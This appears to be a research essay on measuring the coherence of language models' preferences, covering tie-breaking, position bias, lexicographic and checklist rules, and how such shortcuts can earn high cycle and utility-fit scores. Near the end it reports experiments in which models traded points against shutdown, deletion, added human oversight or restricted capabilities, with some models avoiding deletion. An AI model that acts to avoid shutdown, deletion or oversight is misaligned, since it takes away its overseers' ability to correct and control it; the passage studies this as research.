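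Three outcomes can then form a cycle only if they all belong to the same class. If only two do, the third beats both or loses to both, so no cycle forms. The chance that all three share a class is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, and coin flips produce a cycle in a quarter of those triples. The cycle rate is therefore 1/36, or about 2.8%.

The utility fit is reduced more. Two thirds of held-out pairs combine different classes, and the fitted utilities can predict all of them. The other third depend on coin flips that can't be predicted from the remaining answers, so the predictions are right only half the time. On average the fit cannot exceed 2/3 + 1/6 = 5/6, or about 83%.

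With k equal classes, the cycle rate is 1/(4k²) and the highest possible fit is 1 − 1/(2k):

| Classes | Cycle rate | Highest utility fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 75% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 83.3% |
| 6 | 0.7% | 91.7% |
| 10 | 0.25% | 95% |

A model that distinguished only six levels of value would have a cycle rate below 1%, as Mazeika and colleagues report for the largest models they tested. Real models are unlikely to sort outcomes this neatly. GPT-4o's utility fit of 92.0% would match six levels, but its cycle rate of about 2.5% is closer to what three levels would produce.

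Now suppose the three-class model settles ties alphabetically, which is an item-level rule. On a list of 500 outcomes, each outcome could receive 2,000, 1,000 or 0 points for its class, plus 1 to 500 points for its alphabetical position, and the model would always choose the outcome with the higher total. Its cycle rate falls from 2.8% to 0%, and its utility fit can rise from 83% to 100%. The model has acquired no new values, and its preferences between classes are unchanged.

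A fixed tie-breaking rule can also raise decisiveness. If the model had flipped a new coin for each answer instead of repeating its first one, twenty answers per pair would have given an average confidence of about 86%. The alphabetical rule raises this to 100%.

A penalty on cycles would push the three-class model towards a fixed tie-breaking rule, because the only cycles left to remove are within the classes. Whether training produces such a rule depends on whether the model has a slight bias that training can amplify. No published experiment has tested this.

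### Why settling each pair separately doesn't help

A tie-breaker improves coherence only if each outcome carries its score from one comparison to the next. Consider a rule that counts the letters in both names, then picks the alphabetically earlier outcome if the total is even and the later one if it is odd. The rule is fixed and always gives the same answer to the same question. Applied to a horse, a kite and a mug, it gives these results:

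- "Horse" and "kite" have nine letters together, so the rule picks the kite.
- "Kite" and "mug" have seven, so it picks the mug.
- "Horse" and "mug" have eight, so it picks the horse.

The mug beats the kite, the kite beats the horse, and the horse beats the mug. If names are equally likely to have an odd or even number of letters, a quarter of triples form a cycle like this, the same rate as if coin flips decided each comparison. The rule is perfectly decisive, but the kite has no score of its own that could make its comparisons with the horse and the mug consistent.

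Some evidence suggests that models have stable leanings in choices that are supposed to be arbitrary. In a self-published audit, Alonso (2026) collected 48,316 one-word answers from 42 models that had to choose between words such as "sweet" and "bitter". The models picked the first option 60.4% of the time. After combining the answers from both word orders, Alonso still found strong preferences for particular words. The models chose "sweet" over "bitter" in 90.6% of answers, "smooth" over "rough" in 88.3% and "quiet" over "loud" in 87.1%.

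These leanings could work as tie-breakers, but they could also reflect ordinary associations, since people tend to like sweet things too. A preference for "sweet" over "bitter" doesn't show that "sweet" has a score that applies in other pairs. To find out, a researcher would need to also compare "sweet" with "quiet" and "smooth", and count the cycles.

### Indifference and incomparability

If a model chooses each of two outcomes half the time, it may be indifferent, valuing them equally, or it may have no settled ranking of them. Philosophers call the second case incomparability, and Mazeika and colleagues call it a preferential gap. The completeness condition allows indifference but not gaps, yet a forced-choice survey records both as 50/50.

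The small-improvement test distinguishes indifference from incomparability. Suppose a model has no preference between restoring a chapel and restoring ten hectares of wetland. A researcher then increases the wetland to eleven hectares, which the model prefers to ten. If the model was indifferent, meaning it valued the two original options equally, it should now prefer the wetland to the chapel. If the options were incomparable, it may still have no preference. The philosopher Joseph Raz treated this continued lack of preference as the mark of incommensurable values in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986).

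No utility function can represent the second pattern, because it would have to give the chapel the same utility as each wetland while giving the larger wetland a higher utility than the smaller one.

The size of the improvement matters because a language model's answers are noisy. In a Thurstonian model with equal variances, a language model that is indifferent between the chapel and the original wetland should choose the improved wetland over either one equally often. If it chooses the improved wetland over the original 95% of the time, it should also choose it over the chapel 95% of the time. A result near 50% would suggest a gap, and twenty answers would usually be enough to see the difference. If the improved wetland beats the original only 54% of the time, a researcher would need roughly 1,200 answers to reliably distinguish 54% from 50%.

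An intermediate result, such as 70%, would be hard to interpret. The model might have a partial gap, or it might just compare a wetland with a chapel less precisely than it compares two wetlands. A value ladder, which repeats the test over a series of improvements, provides more evidence.

A fixed tie-breaker hides both conditions. If training taught the model to choose the chapel every time because "chapel" comes before "wetland" alphabetically, the survey records a strong preference, and researchers have no reason to run the test.

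### Why some ties are worth keeping

Some researchers train models to treat certain options as equal. In ordinary preference training, a model is given pairs of replies in which one is labelled as better, and learns to favour replies like that one. If the better replies also tend to be longer, the model may learn to favour length. Length is then a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label without making a reply better.

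Tie training adds pairs of equally good replies and labels each reply as the winner equally often. This should weaken spurious preferences, and according to *Selective Tie Learning* (2026), Moya and colleagues (2026) showed that it does in aggregate. *Selective Tie Learning* extends the method by choosing, from a fixed pool and within a limited training budget, the ties that most influence the model's reliance on spurious features.

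To see why ties have this effect, suppose a model scores replies by adding a weight for quality and a weight for length. Two replies are equally good, but the longer one scores 2 points more for its length. If the logistic function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) turns the difference in scores into a probability, the model picks the longer reply σ(2) ≈ 88% of the time.

The training loss for each label is −ln of the probability the model gives the labelled winner. The loss is 0.13 when the longer reply is the labelled winner and 2.13 when the shorter one is, for a total of 2.25. If the model gave both replies the same score, the total would be 1.39, the minimum. Training therefore lowers the weight on length. The weight on quality has no effect on this pair, because the replies are equally good.

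A reward for decisiveness pushes in the opposite direction. If the reward is |2P − 1|, where P is the probability of choosing the longer reply, its value for the same pair is 0.76 while the model favours length and 0 once it doesn't. When two replies are equal in quality, a model of this kind can become decisive only by giving weight to something other than quality.

Breaking ties arbitrarily is harmless under a lexicographic rule, which consults length only when two options are exactly tied in quality. But a model that learns an added weight on length will also apply it when quality differs. In the example above, a reply that was 1 point better but 2 points shorter would lose. Researchers don't know which kind of tie-breaker coherence training would produce. The calculation also treats the model's scores as a simple sum, which is only an approximation for a neural network.

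*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* uses decisiveness as a sign of a model's condition. The researchers fine-tuned models on synthetic documents describing an invented reality, either directly or by "grafting", which means training an earlier version of the model and adding the resulting changes to the finished one. They then measured μ-decisiveness, the average of |2P(x over y) − 1| across pairs of items, and treated any loss as damage:

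| Model | Before | Direct training | Grafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 65.3 | 33.4 | 44.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 84.8 | 41.6 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67.7 | 56.8 | 63.4 |

The scores are multiplied by 100. The two smaller models' scores are averages over four trained behaviours, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only one behaviour and one training run.

μ-decisiveness is calculated from the fitted Thurstonian model's probabilities, so it differs between the two kinds of tie-breaker. A three-class model that flips one coin per pair and sticks to the result is perfectly decisive in its raw answers, but its fitted utilities within each class are nearly equal, so its μ-decisiveness would be only somewhat above 67. If it broke ties alphabetically instead, its μ-decisiveness would be close to 100.

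A drop in μ-decisiveness could therefore mean that a model has lost its tie-breakers but kept its values. Damage is more plausible in these experiments, because other measures also got worse. After direct training, for example, Qwen3-14B gave the fictional Tyrell Corporation a 53% chance of being real, up from 3%. The ambiguity would matter more if a developer rewarded a model for high μ-decisiveness, since an alphabetical tie-breaker would then count as an improvement.

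### Always choosing "A"

A model that answers "A" to every question ignores the outcomes entirely. Its coherence score depends on how the researchers arrange the options.

| Arrangement | Cycle rate | Utility fit | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options always follow one master list | 0% | up to 100% | 100% |
| A program draws the order once for each pair | 25% | about 50% | 100% |
| Researchers ask in both orders and average | 0%, 25% or 100% | no better than chance | 50% |

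In the first arrangement, a program pairs outcomes from a list and always makes the earlier one Option A. If the list runs kayak, horse, mug, a model that always picks Option A chooses the kayak over the horse and the mug, and the horse over the mug. Its answers reproduce the order of the list, so they form a perfectly consistent ranking. Someone could set up a survey this way by accident, since looping through a list is the simplest way to generate every pair.

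If the order of the two options is drawn at random once for each pair, and a model always picks option A, its choice within each pair is effectively a separate coin flip. The model gives the same answer every time a pair is repeated, so it looks completely decisive, but its cycle rate is no better than chance.

If a model always chooses by position, averaging over both orders makes each outcome win exactly half the time, so every pair is a tie. The cycle rate is then 0% if ties can never form part of a cycle, 25% if a new coin flip settles each tie, and 100% if a tie counts as compatible with either direction, because every triple can then complete a loop. A training program that averaged over both orders and ignored ties would give this model a perfect cycle score, though a reward for decisiveness would penalise it.

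The habit of choosing by position is easy to detect if a program instead asks about x and y, then y and z, then z and x, with the options in that order. A model that always answers "A" will choose x over y, y over z, and z over x, producing a cycle in every triple.

### How averaging hides a position effect

Most models are less extreme and respond to both content and position. Let d be the strength of a model's preference for x over y, and b the strength of its lean towards the first option. Both are in log-odds, the scale on which the logistic function σ works. The probability of choosing x is

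σ(d + b) when x comes first, and σ(d − b) when x comes second.

With b = 3 and d = 0.2, the model picks x 96.1% of the time when x comes first and 5.7% of the time when it comes second. Position almost entirely determines the answer, but the average is 50.9%, which counts as a preference for x under a 50% threshold.

The average is above 50% whenever d is positive and below 50% whenever d is negative, no matter how large b is. If researchers knew the exact probabilities, a model that chose the first option 95% of the time could therefore have a cycle rate of 0% and a perfect utility fit. Averaging recovers the direction of the weak preference but hides the fact that this preference determines very few individual answers.

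With a limited number of answers, the position effect also creates ties. The model in this example would split twenty answers (ten in each order) evenly 47% of the time, favour x 33% and favour y 20%. A model with the same preference but no position effect would tie only 16% of the time. If a scoring rule ignores cycles that include ties, a stronger position bias can therefore lower the measured cycle rate.

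This model's average confidence would be close to 50% on such pairs, which would help researchers detect it. But a model that responded only to content and had no preference would also average close to 50%. To distinguish the two, researchers need to report the results for each order separately.

In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues use three measures to distinguish such cases when models judge other models' work. Repetition stability is how often a judge gives the same verdict when it sees the same prompt again, and position consistency is how often it picks the same answer after the order is swapped. Preference fairness describes whether its inconsistent verdicts favour one position. The model above would have high repetition stability but very low position consistency, whereas a model that chose at random would score poorly on both.

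### Slots and labels

In the usual format, the first option is labelled "A". A model that favours it may be responding to its position in the prompt or to its label. Swapping the two outcomes doesn't separate these explanations, because the first option is still labelled "A". Researchers have to change the labels or print Option B above Option A.

*When Voice Matters* (2025) tested this in a speech model, Qwen2-Audio-7B-Instruct. The model consistently avoided the first of three options labelled A, B and C, whatever the option contained. It still did so when the labels were 1, 2 and 3, so the bias isn't an aversion to the letter "A". But the model could be avoiding the first label in a series, such as "A" or "1", rather than the first position. Shuffling the labels, for example to B, C, A, would distinguish the two.

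Mazeika and colleagues tried several pairs of labels for the two options, including Red and Blue, Alpha and Beta, and X and Y. The utility rankings of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed much the same, which shows that they are robust to relabelling. The models could still have a position bias, because the standard procedure averages over both orders of the options before fitting the utilities.

Random labels would defeat a rule of always answering "A", but a model that always chose the first option could still copy whichever label appeared there.

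### Position bias in recent models

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured coherence and position bias in the same twelve models. Each question offered two investment portfolios, described by expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. The researchers also offered each model two identical portfolios and calculated a reflexivity index:

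1 − |P(A) − P(B)| / (P(A) + P(B))

The index is 1 if the model chooses both labels equally often and 0 if it always chooses the same one. The transitivity index covers cases where the model prefers the first portfolio to the second and the second to the third, or the reverse. It is the share of those cases in which the model's choice between the first and third is consistent with the other two choices. Random choices would score 0.5 on average.

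| Model | Reflexivity | Transitivity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 1.000 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.000 | 0.968 |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.001 | 0.983 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.072 | 0.857 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.836 | 0.994 |

GPT-4o chose the same label more than 99% of the time when the portfolios were identical, yet its preferences between different portfolios were perfectly transitive. Both results can hold because Buchanan and Foster removed the position effect before measuring transitivity. They asked each question in both orders and took half the difference between the two log-odds, which cancels any constant bias towards one position.

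Buchanan and Foster state that the bias has no economic consequence because it appears only when the portfolios are exactly the same. Their own appendix contradicts this. For seven open models, they counted how often the choice stayed in the same position after an order swap, so that position and not content determined the result:

- When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, this happened in none of 1,260 comparisons.
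- When one portfolio had a higher return but also a higher risk, it happened in 14% of comparisons.
- When the researchers' utility formula rated the portfolios as equally good, it happened in 42%.

Position had no effect on the easiest choices but often decided the close ones. With the position effect removed, the average strength of preference was 6.1 log-odds in the first group, 4.2 in the second and 1.8 in the third.

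Buchanan and Foster also tested whether adding a third portfolio, worse than both of the others, changed the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. It did in every model, which violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. They say that this failure varies strongly with position bias, but across the twelve pairs of scores they publish, the correlation between the two indices is only about 0.24. Gemma 2 (9B), for example, treated identical portfolios fairly evenly but was among the models most affected by the third portfolio.

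Asking models to reason before answering made the position effect larger in all four small models tested this way, and reversed its direction in Qwen 3 (8B). In Llama 3.1 (8B), the effect rose from 0.17 to 2.63 log-odds. The weight on expected return also rose, but by a smaller factor in each model. Larger models trained specifically to reason may behave differently.

*AudioJudge* (2025) found a similar position bias when models compared pairs of speech recordings. GPT-4o-Audio, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the first recording when judging the words spoken, while Gemini 2.0 Flash showed no reliable preference for either position. On recordings that people had rated for quality, the bias grew as the two ratings got closer.

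*One Bias After Another* (2026) found position bias in reward models, which score replies to train other models. The researchers moved the correct answer to a multiple-choice question between positions A and D, and found deviations of 2% to 28% across positions. Every reward model they tested had a statistically significant bias. A language model trained on such scores could learn the same bias, although the study did not test for this.

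### Does always choosing "A" mean indifference?

Mazeika and colleagues defend order averaging by arguing that models use a fixed letter to express indifference. They report that GPT-4o tends to answer "A" in both orders when it has no clear preference, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet tends to answer "B". On this interpretation, ten answers for each option accurately reflect a tie rather than a bias.

GPT-4o's choices between a car and various sums of money fit this interpretation, but they also fit a constant position effect, which would override content only when d is smaller than b. A small-improvement test would be more informative. If GPT-4o valued the car at $3,000, it should choose $3,100 over the car. If it still answered "A" in both orders at $3,500 or $4,000, the cause would more likely be a position bias or a preferential gap.

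The portfolio data allow another test. If each model simply added a constant lean towards one position, the size of that lean on ordinary questions would predict how often the model chose its favoured label when the portfolios were identical. The prediction in this table comes from applying the logistic function to the average position effects that Buchanan and Foster report, and the observed share comes from their reflexivity index:

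| Model | Average position effect | Predicted share | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 1.38 | 80% | over 99.9% |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.30 | 58% | 99% |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | −0.57 | 64% | nearly 100% |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.38 | 59% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.59 | 64% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.17 | 54% | 58% |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.72 | 67% | 60% |

In the first five models, the lean is much stronger on identical portfolios than a constant bias would predict. This suggests that these models respond to ties differently from other choices, which supports Mazeika and colleagues. The last two models show no such difference.

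The test is limited because its average effects can hide opposite leans on different questions. The estimate for Qwen 3 (8B) also changed from 0.30 to about −0.97 when Buchanan and Foster used a different sample of portfolios. Models may also recognise that two descriptions are identical, which would not happen with a kayak and a horse of equal value. Among the portfolios that the formula rated as equally good, position decided only 42% of choices. This could mean that equal value alone doesn't make models choose by position, or that the formula failed to find true ties.

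Position can override a model's preference as well as decide the choice when it has none. In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) classify preferences as robust, fragile or indifferent to separate harmless tie-breaking from distorted judgment. They find that order effects can lead models to choose strictly inferior options. In the portfolio experiment, by contrast, position never changed the choice when one option was better in both respects. The risk therefore probably depends on how easily a model can tell which option is better.

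A model's habit of answering "A" may therefore reflect indifference in some cases and bias in others. Averaging is a reasonable way to estimate a ranking in either case, but it is less suitable as the only safeguard in training, because a model could keep a strong position bias and still get a perfect transitivity score.

### Penalising position bias

Developers can penalise position bias during training. When Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 (8B) to follow a chosen attitude to risk, they added penalties to prevent "degenerate" solutions, including always favouring the first label. One penalty applied when the model gave different log-odds to the labels of two identical portfolios. Another applied when swapping the order of two portfolios did not reverse the log-odds.

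An earlier version of the training, without these penalties, shows why they might be needed. For a model meant to be almost indifferent to risk, the reflexivity index fell to 0.606, from 0.836 in the original model. The researchers explain that the training signal was numerically so weak that position dominated the model's choices. In the later version, with the penalties, the index rose to 0.994 and the model chose the first of two identical portfolios 49.9% of the time. That version also used a stronger signal and more training data, so the penalties may not account for all of the improvement.

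The penalty on identical portfolios rewards the model for staying at 50/50, as tie training does. A developer who penalised only order effects, and also rewarded decisiveness and transitivity, would instead reward the model for ranking equally valuable outcomes. Suppose x, y and z are three different outcomes of equal value. To satisfy all three conditions, the model must choose the same outcome from each pair in both orders, choose it nearly every time, and avoid a loop in its choices. It can only do this by ranking x, y and z in a strict order. Since the outcomes are equally valuable, the order has to come from something else, such as the length or wording of their descriptions.

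## Ranking by a surface feature or by a single attribute

A model might decide every comparison by the length or wording of the descriptions, even when the outcomes differ in value. Or it might compare outcomes on one real attribute, such as the number of lives saved, and ignore the others. Either rule scores each outcome separately, so the resulting preferences can't form cycles. Paraphrasing the descriptions could expose a rule based on length or wording, but not one based on a real attribute, because a paraphrase leaves the attribute unchanged.

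### Rules that depend only on wording

The table lists four outcomes with three features that a model could use to rank them:

| Outcome | Alphabetical position | Words | Largest number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clinic treats 40 patients | 1 | 5 | 40 |
| Doctors cure 12 small children of malaria | 2 | 7 | 12 |
| Floods destroy 900 homes | 3 | 4 | 900 |
| You win 3 tickets to Paris | 4 | 6 | 3 |

A model that always chose the outcome with the larger number would rank the floods first, then the clinic, the children and the tickets. It would prefer a disaster to a cure for malaria, but it would pass the usual checks:

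- The numbers stay the same after an order swap, so the model's choices do too.
- Suppose researchers hold out the comparison between the floods and the children. The model still picks the floods over the clinic and the clinic over the children, so the fitted utilities predict the missing choice correctly.
- Suppose they add a held-out item, "Volunteers plant 70 trees beside a new motorway". The model places it between the floods and the clinic, and all four new choices agree with the old ranking.

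Alphabetical order and length would pass these checks in the same way, although they would put the trees in different places.

Suppose researchers paraphrase the first outcome as "Forty patients receive treatment at a local clinic". Its alphabetical position falls from first to third, and it becomes the longest description on the original list. A model that ranked outcomes alphabetically or by length would change some of its choices, but one that chose the largest number would not, provided it treated "forty" and "40" alike.

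A model that ranked outcomes alphabetically would reverse half its choices if researchers paraphrased both options and each paraphrase had a new, unrelated alphabetical position. If they paraphrased only one option, the model would reverse a third of its choices, because a choice changes only when the other option lies between the old position and the new one. Ordinary paraphrasing is less likely to expose a model that ranks by length, since a complicated outcome usually needs a long description however someone phrases it. Researchers would have to vary the length deliberately.

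Researchers could expose the largest-number rule by adding an irrelevant number, as in "In a city of 2 million people, a clinic treats 40 patients", or by giving a distance in metres instead of kilometres.

Tone is the hardest of these features to separate from value. People usually describe bad events in negative words, so a model that preferred positive wording would rank the clinic above the floods, as most people would. An ordinary paraphrase would keep the tone and so wouldn't change that ranking. But ranking by tone wouldn't distinguish treating 4,000 patients from treating 40, and it would favour a harmful event described cheerfully.

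There is little direct evidence that models rank outcomes in any of these ways. One hint comes from an earlier experiment described in *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025). Models had to trade points in a game against pain of varying intensity, and some treated "extremely mild" pain as severe, possibly because of the word "extremely".

Other evidence suggests that models don't respond to every feature they see. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, asked models to choose between pairs of drugs with four attributes, each rated low, medium or high. In two control versions, they replaced one attribute with an irrelevant one, either packaging symmetry or the thickness of the label's border. The models named the irrelevant attribute as the most important in at most 0.3% of answers, and a statistical analysis of their choices identified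 it as the main influence in fewer than 2%. However, an attribute explicitly called "packaging symmetry" is easier to dismiss as irrelevant than the length of a description, which isn't labelled.

### One attribute at a time

A lexicographic rule ranks options by the most important attribute and uses the next attribute only to break ties. The name comes from dictionaries, which order words by their first letter, then by their second. For example, a model might rank health programmes by lives saved and consider cost only when two programmes save the same number.

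On a finite list, a lexicographic rule always has a utility function. Suppose the rule ranks programmes by lives saved and uses low cost only to break ties, and each programme has a whole-number score from 1 to 10 on both. Multiplying the first score by 10 and adding the second reproduces the rule's ranking exactly. A programme with scores of 4 and 1 gets 41 points, so it ranks above one with scores of 3 and 10, which gets 40. On this list, nobody could distinguish the lexicographic rule from a weighted sum in which one weight is much larger than the other.

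The two can come apart when attributes vary continuously. The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no utility function can represent a lexicographic rule over two attributes that take any real value. Dean, in *Utility Maximization 2*, a set of lecture notes, gives a short proof. Suppose that a utility function u did exist:

1. For any amount a of the first attribute, u(a, 2) must exceed u(a, 1), so there is an interval between these two utilities.
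2. If b is larger than a, then u(b, 1) must exceed u(a, 2). The intervals for different amounts therefore never overlap.
3. Every interval contains a rational number, so each real number a would have a rational number of its own. This is impossible, because there are more real numbers than rational ones.

The exception doesn't matter in practice for surveys of language models. Every description is a finite string of characters, so all possible descriptions can be put in one infinite list. Dean also proves that any complete and transitive ranking of the items in a list, even an infinite one, has a utility function. So the existence of a utility function never rules out a lexicographic rule over descriptions.

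### Choosing by checklist

An even simpler procedure uses only yes-or-no questions. In *A Million Answers to Twenty Questions*, Mandler, Manzini and Mariotti (2008) analyse an agent that goes through a fixed list of desirable properties. At each step it discards the options that lack the property, unless none has it. Someone buying a used car might check whether the price is acceptable, then whether the car has a manual transmission, then whether it is a sports car.

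Suppose there are eight outcomes, numbered from 8 for the best to 1 for the worst. Three properties are enough to find the best outcome in any selection:

- The outcome is 8, 7, 6 or 5.
- The outcome is 8, 7, 4 or 3.
- The outcome is 8, 6, 4 or 2.

If the available outcomes are 4, 3 and 2, none has the first property, so the agent keeps all three. It then discards 2, which lacks the second property, and 3, which lacks the third, and chooses 4. An agent maximizing a utility function that gives 4 points for the first property, 2 for the second and 1 for the third would make the same choice.

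Mandler and colleagues prove that an agent with a checklist always chooses as if it were maximising a preference ranking. Conversely, any agent that distinguishes n levels of value can use a checklist of k properties, where k is the smallest whole number with 2^k ≥ n. Twenty properties can distinguish a million levels, and nine are enough for the 500 outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues used.

A much shorter checklist could already earn a high coherence score. If each question splits every remaining group in half, k questions sort outcomes into 2^k equal classes. With one coin flip per tied pair, as in the earlier three-class example, the scores would be:

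| Questions | Classes | Cycle rate | Highest utility fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6.3% | 75% |
| 2 | 4 | 1.6% | 87.5% |
| 3 | 8 | 0.4% | 93.8% |
| 4 | 16 | 0.1% | 96.9% |

With enough comparisons to fit the utilities well, a model that judged outcomes by a checklist of three questions could have a lower cycle rate than GPT-4o's 2.5% or so and a higher utility fit than its 92.0%. A model would therefore need to know little about an outcome to score as well as GPT-4o, though this isn't evidence that GPT-4o itself uses a checklist.

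A checklist can still encode careful trade-offs, because a property on it can be as complicated as "the benefits outweigh the costs". Mandler and colleagues discuss a medical rule for giving an antibiotic to children with pneumonia. A doctor withholds the drug if the child has had a fever for less than two days or is under three, and otherwise prescribes it. The same rule can be written as a single property that lists the right decision for every combination of age and fever duration. Whether a checklist is a shortcut depends on its properties, which can't be identified from a table of choices.

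### Ignoring small differences

A lexicographic rule can seem too strict, because a tiny advantage on the first attribute outweighs any disadvantage on the second. A softer version ignores small differences. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) gives the example of an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that the test scores are unreliable. If two candidates are within three IQ points of each other, the employer treats them as equally intelligent and hires the more experienced one.

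This adjustment can create a cycle. Take three options with scores of (3,1), (2,2) and (1,3) on two attributes, and treat a gap of 1 or less on the first attribute as a tie:

- (2,2) beats (3,1), because the first attribute is tied and 2 is more than 1.
- (1,3) beats (2,2), because the first attribute is tied and 3 is more than 2.
- (3,1) beats (1,3), because the gap on the first attribute is 2.

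Without the threshold, the first attribute decides every comparison, so the ranking is (3,1), (2,2), (1,3), with no cycle. Training that penalised cycles could therefore push a model from the more flexible rule to the cruder one. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and no published experiment seems to have tested it.

The pressure might be weak, because the threshold rule produces few cycles on a typical list. If the two attributes are independent and evenly spread, a threshold of one tenth of the first attribute's range gives a cycle rate of about 0.4%, and no threshold gives a rate above 4.2%. If outcomes with more of one attribute always have less of the other, the rate is six times as high at the same threshold.

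Training could also remove the cycle by teaching the model to weigh both attributes. For example, adding the first score to 0.9 times the second gives totals of 3.9, 3.8 and 3.7. The cycle penalty doesn't favor this solution over the strict rule, since neither produces cycles.

A model's preferences can form a cycle even when it takes every attribute into account. Suppose it compares two options attribute by attribute and adds up the advantages on each side, but counts a gap of 2 as only √2 ≈ 1.41 times a gap of 1. Let x, y and z have scores of (1,2,3), (2,3,1) and (3,1,2). Option y beats x because its two advantages of 1 add up to 2, while its one disadvantage, a gap of 2, counts for only 1.41. By the same calculation, z beats y and x beats z, which completes the cycle. A model that considered only the first attribute would rank z over y over x, with no cycle.

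Tversky proves a general version of this result. With three or more attributes, a rule that adds up differences in this way is transitive only if each difference counts in proportion to its size, which makes the rule equivalent to a weighted sum. With one attribute, the rule is always transitive. A model that considers every attribute can therefore get a worse coherence score than a model that considers only one.

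Tversky also looked for such cycles in people. He offered students five gambles, ranging from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00. He expected them to choose the larger prize when the odds were similar and the better odds when the odds were far apart. From a preliminary session with 18 students, he selected the eight who seemed most likely to choose this way. Six of them had cycles in their majority choices, and for five the violation of transitivity was statistically significant.

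Researchers dispute how far this applies to people in general. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) write in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* that Tversky's finding remained controversial because his analysis did not allow each participant to have a different true preference order. Birnbaum (2010) found in four later studies that most people combine attributes. Two changes that were each too small to reverse a preference could reverse it together, which can't happen if people consult attributes strictly one at a time.

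Tversky did not regard the threshold rule as necessarily irrational. When options are complicated and information is unreliable, the rule may approximate a person's true preferences well and save effort, even though it fails in some constructed cases. On this view, removing every preference cycle could make a model's choices worse.

### Do models weigh several attributes?

Models can choose by a single attribute when a prompt encourages it. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) estimates how much models would pay for particular features. When Gemini 3.1 Pro played a student in that study, price alone perfectly predicted its choices. The researchers attribute this to the role, which told the model to choose the most budget-friendly option. In another case, a model seemed to equate a higher price with more comfort and preferred the more expensive option. Neither pattern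 gives a meaningful estimate of what a feature is worth to the model, but if a model always chooses the cheapest option, or always the most expensive, its choices are perfectly transitive.

The best evidence that models weigh attributes comes from *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026), which offered 12 models a choice between a standard product and a premium one and varied the premium product's price or quality. On average, doubling the price ratio between the two products lowered the share of premium choices by 15 percentage points, and doubling the quality ratio raised it by 44. All ten models in this part of the analysis responded to both attributes.

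These results are hard to reconcile with a strict priority for either price or quality. The premium product was always better and more expensive, so a model that put quality first would always have chosen it, and a model that put price first never would have. A price threshold doesn't explain the results either, because it would make the model respond to changes in price but not in quality. The remaining possibility is that a model used price for some products and quality for others.

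The weights were not stable, though. When Sun and colleagues described a purchase as a treat instead of an ordinary purchase, the share of premium choices rose by 248%. This might be reasonable, since people often want better quality in a treat. Having the buyer pay with a gift card instead of from a checking account raised the share by 36%, which is harder to justify because the buyer kept any unspent balance in both cases.

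Freedman and Toni found that a weighted sum of four attributes predicted 80.4% of models' choices on new problems. Adding the attributes with equal weights was 11% less accurate, and counting the attributes on which each option was better was 17% less accurate. Neither of these simpler rules is lexicographic, however. A lexicographic rule compares options on the most important attribute and uses the next one only to break a tie. On the study's three-level scale, a weighted sum with weights of 27, 9, 3 and 1 would make exactly the same choices as a lexicographic rule, so a weighted sum could also fit a model that never trades one attribute off against another.

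Their interventions don't settle the question either. In 314 cases, the attribute a model named as most important differed from the one the weighted sum identified. Setting the identified attribute to "medium" for both options changed the choice in 59.6% of these cases, and doing the same to the named attribute changed it in 30.6%. Under strict priority, at most one of the two attributes could affect the choice in any given case, so the percentages could total at most 100, and their actual total of 90.2 is within that limit.

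Mikaelson and colleagues tested whether models respond to how much is at stake. A model chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points, with the stated goal of maximising them. In five versions of the test, choosing 3 also brought a penalty, which was reduced computing power, restricted capabilities, more human oversight, shutdown or deletion. The penalty's intensity ranged from 0 to 10. A sixth version offered free time as a reward for choosing 2. Eight models each faced all six versions, giving 48 combinations, and answered 50 times at every intensity.

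In 23 of the 48 combinations, the model's choices varied systematically with intensity. *Beyond Mimicry* counts only five combinations as meaningful trade-offs. In one of these, Gemini 2.5 Pro gradually chose 3 less often as the restriction on its capabilities became more severe. In the other four, the model's choices switched abruptly at some intensity. Another 17 combinations showed a weak trade-off, and 26 showed none.

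These numbers probably understate how many models can make trade-offs. A model that always chose 3 would simply be following its instructions. The criteria are also strict. Choices had to move in one direction at every step to count as a meaningful trade-off, and random variation can easily break that pattern. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's response to capability restrictions counts as weak even though the frequency of its main choice varied by 100 percentage points. *Beyond Mimicry* acknowledges that its thresholds are somewhat arbitrary.

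An apparent trade-off may involve only one goal. A model might avoid deletion only because a deleted model can't earn more points. To test this, the researchers repeated the experiment and told the models it was the final round. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices hardly changed, which counts against this explanation. GPT-5's response to capability restrictions was no longer statistically significant, but the estimated effect fell only from −0.20 to −0.16. The repeat used 10 answers per intensity instead of 50, so the smaller sample could explain the loss of significance.

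The deletion results also show the difference between strict priority and a trade-off. Claude 4.1 Opus switched between intensities 0 and 1, as if any threat of deletion outweighed the points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched between 4 and 5, so it accepted a small threat but not a large one.

### When strict priority is a considered view

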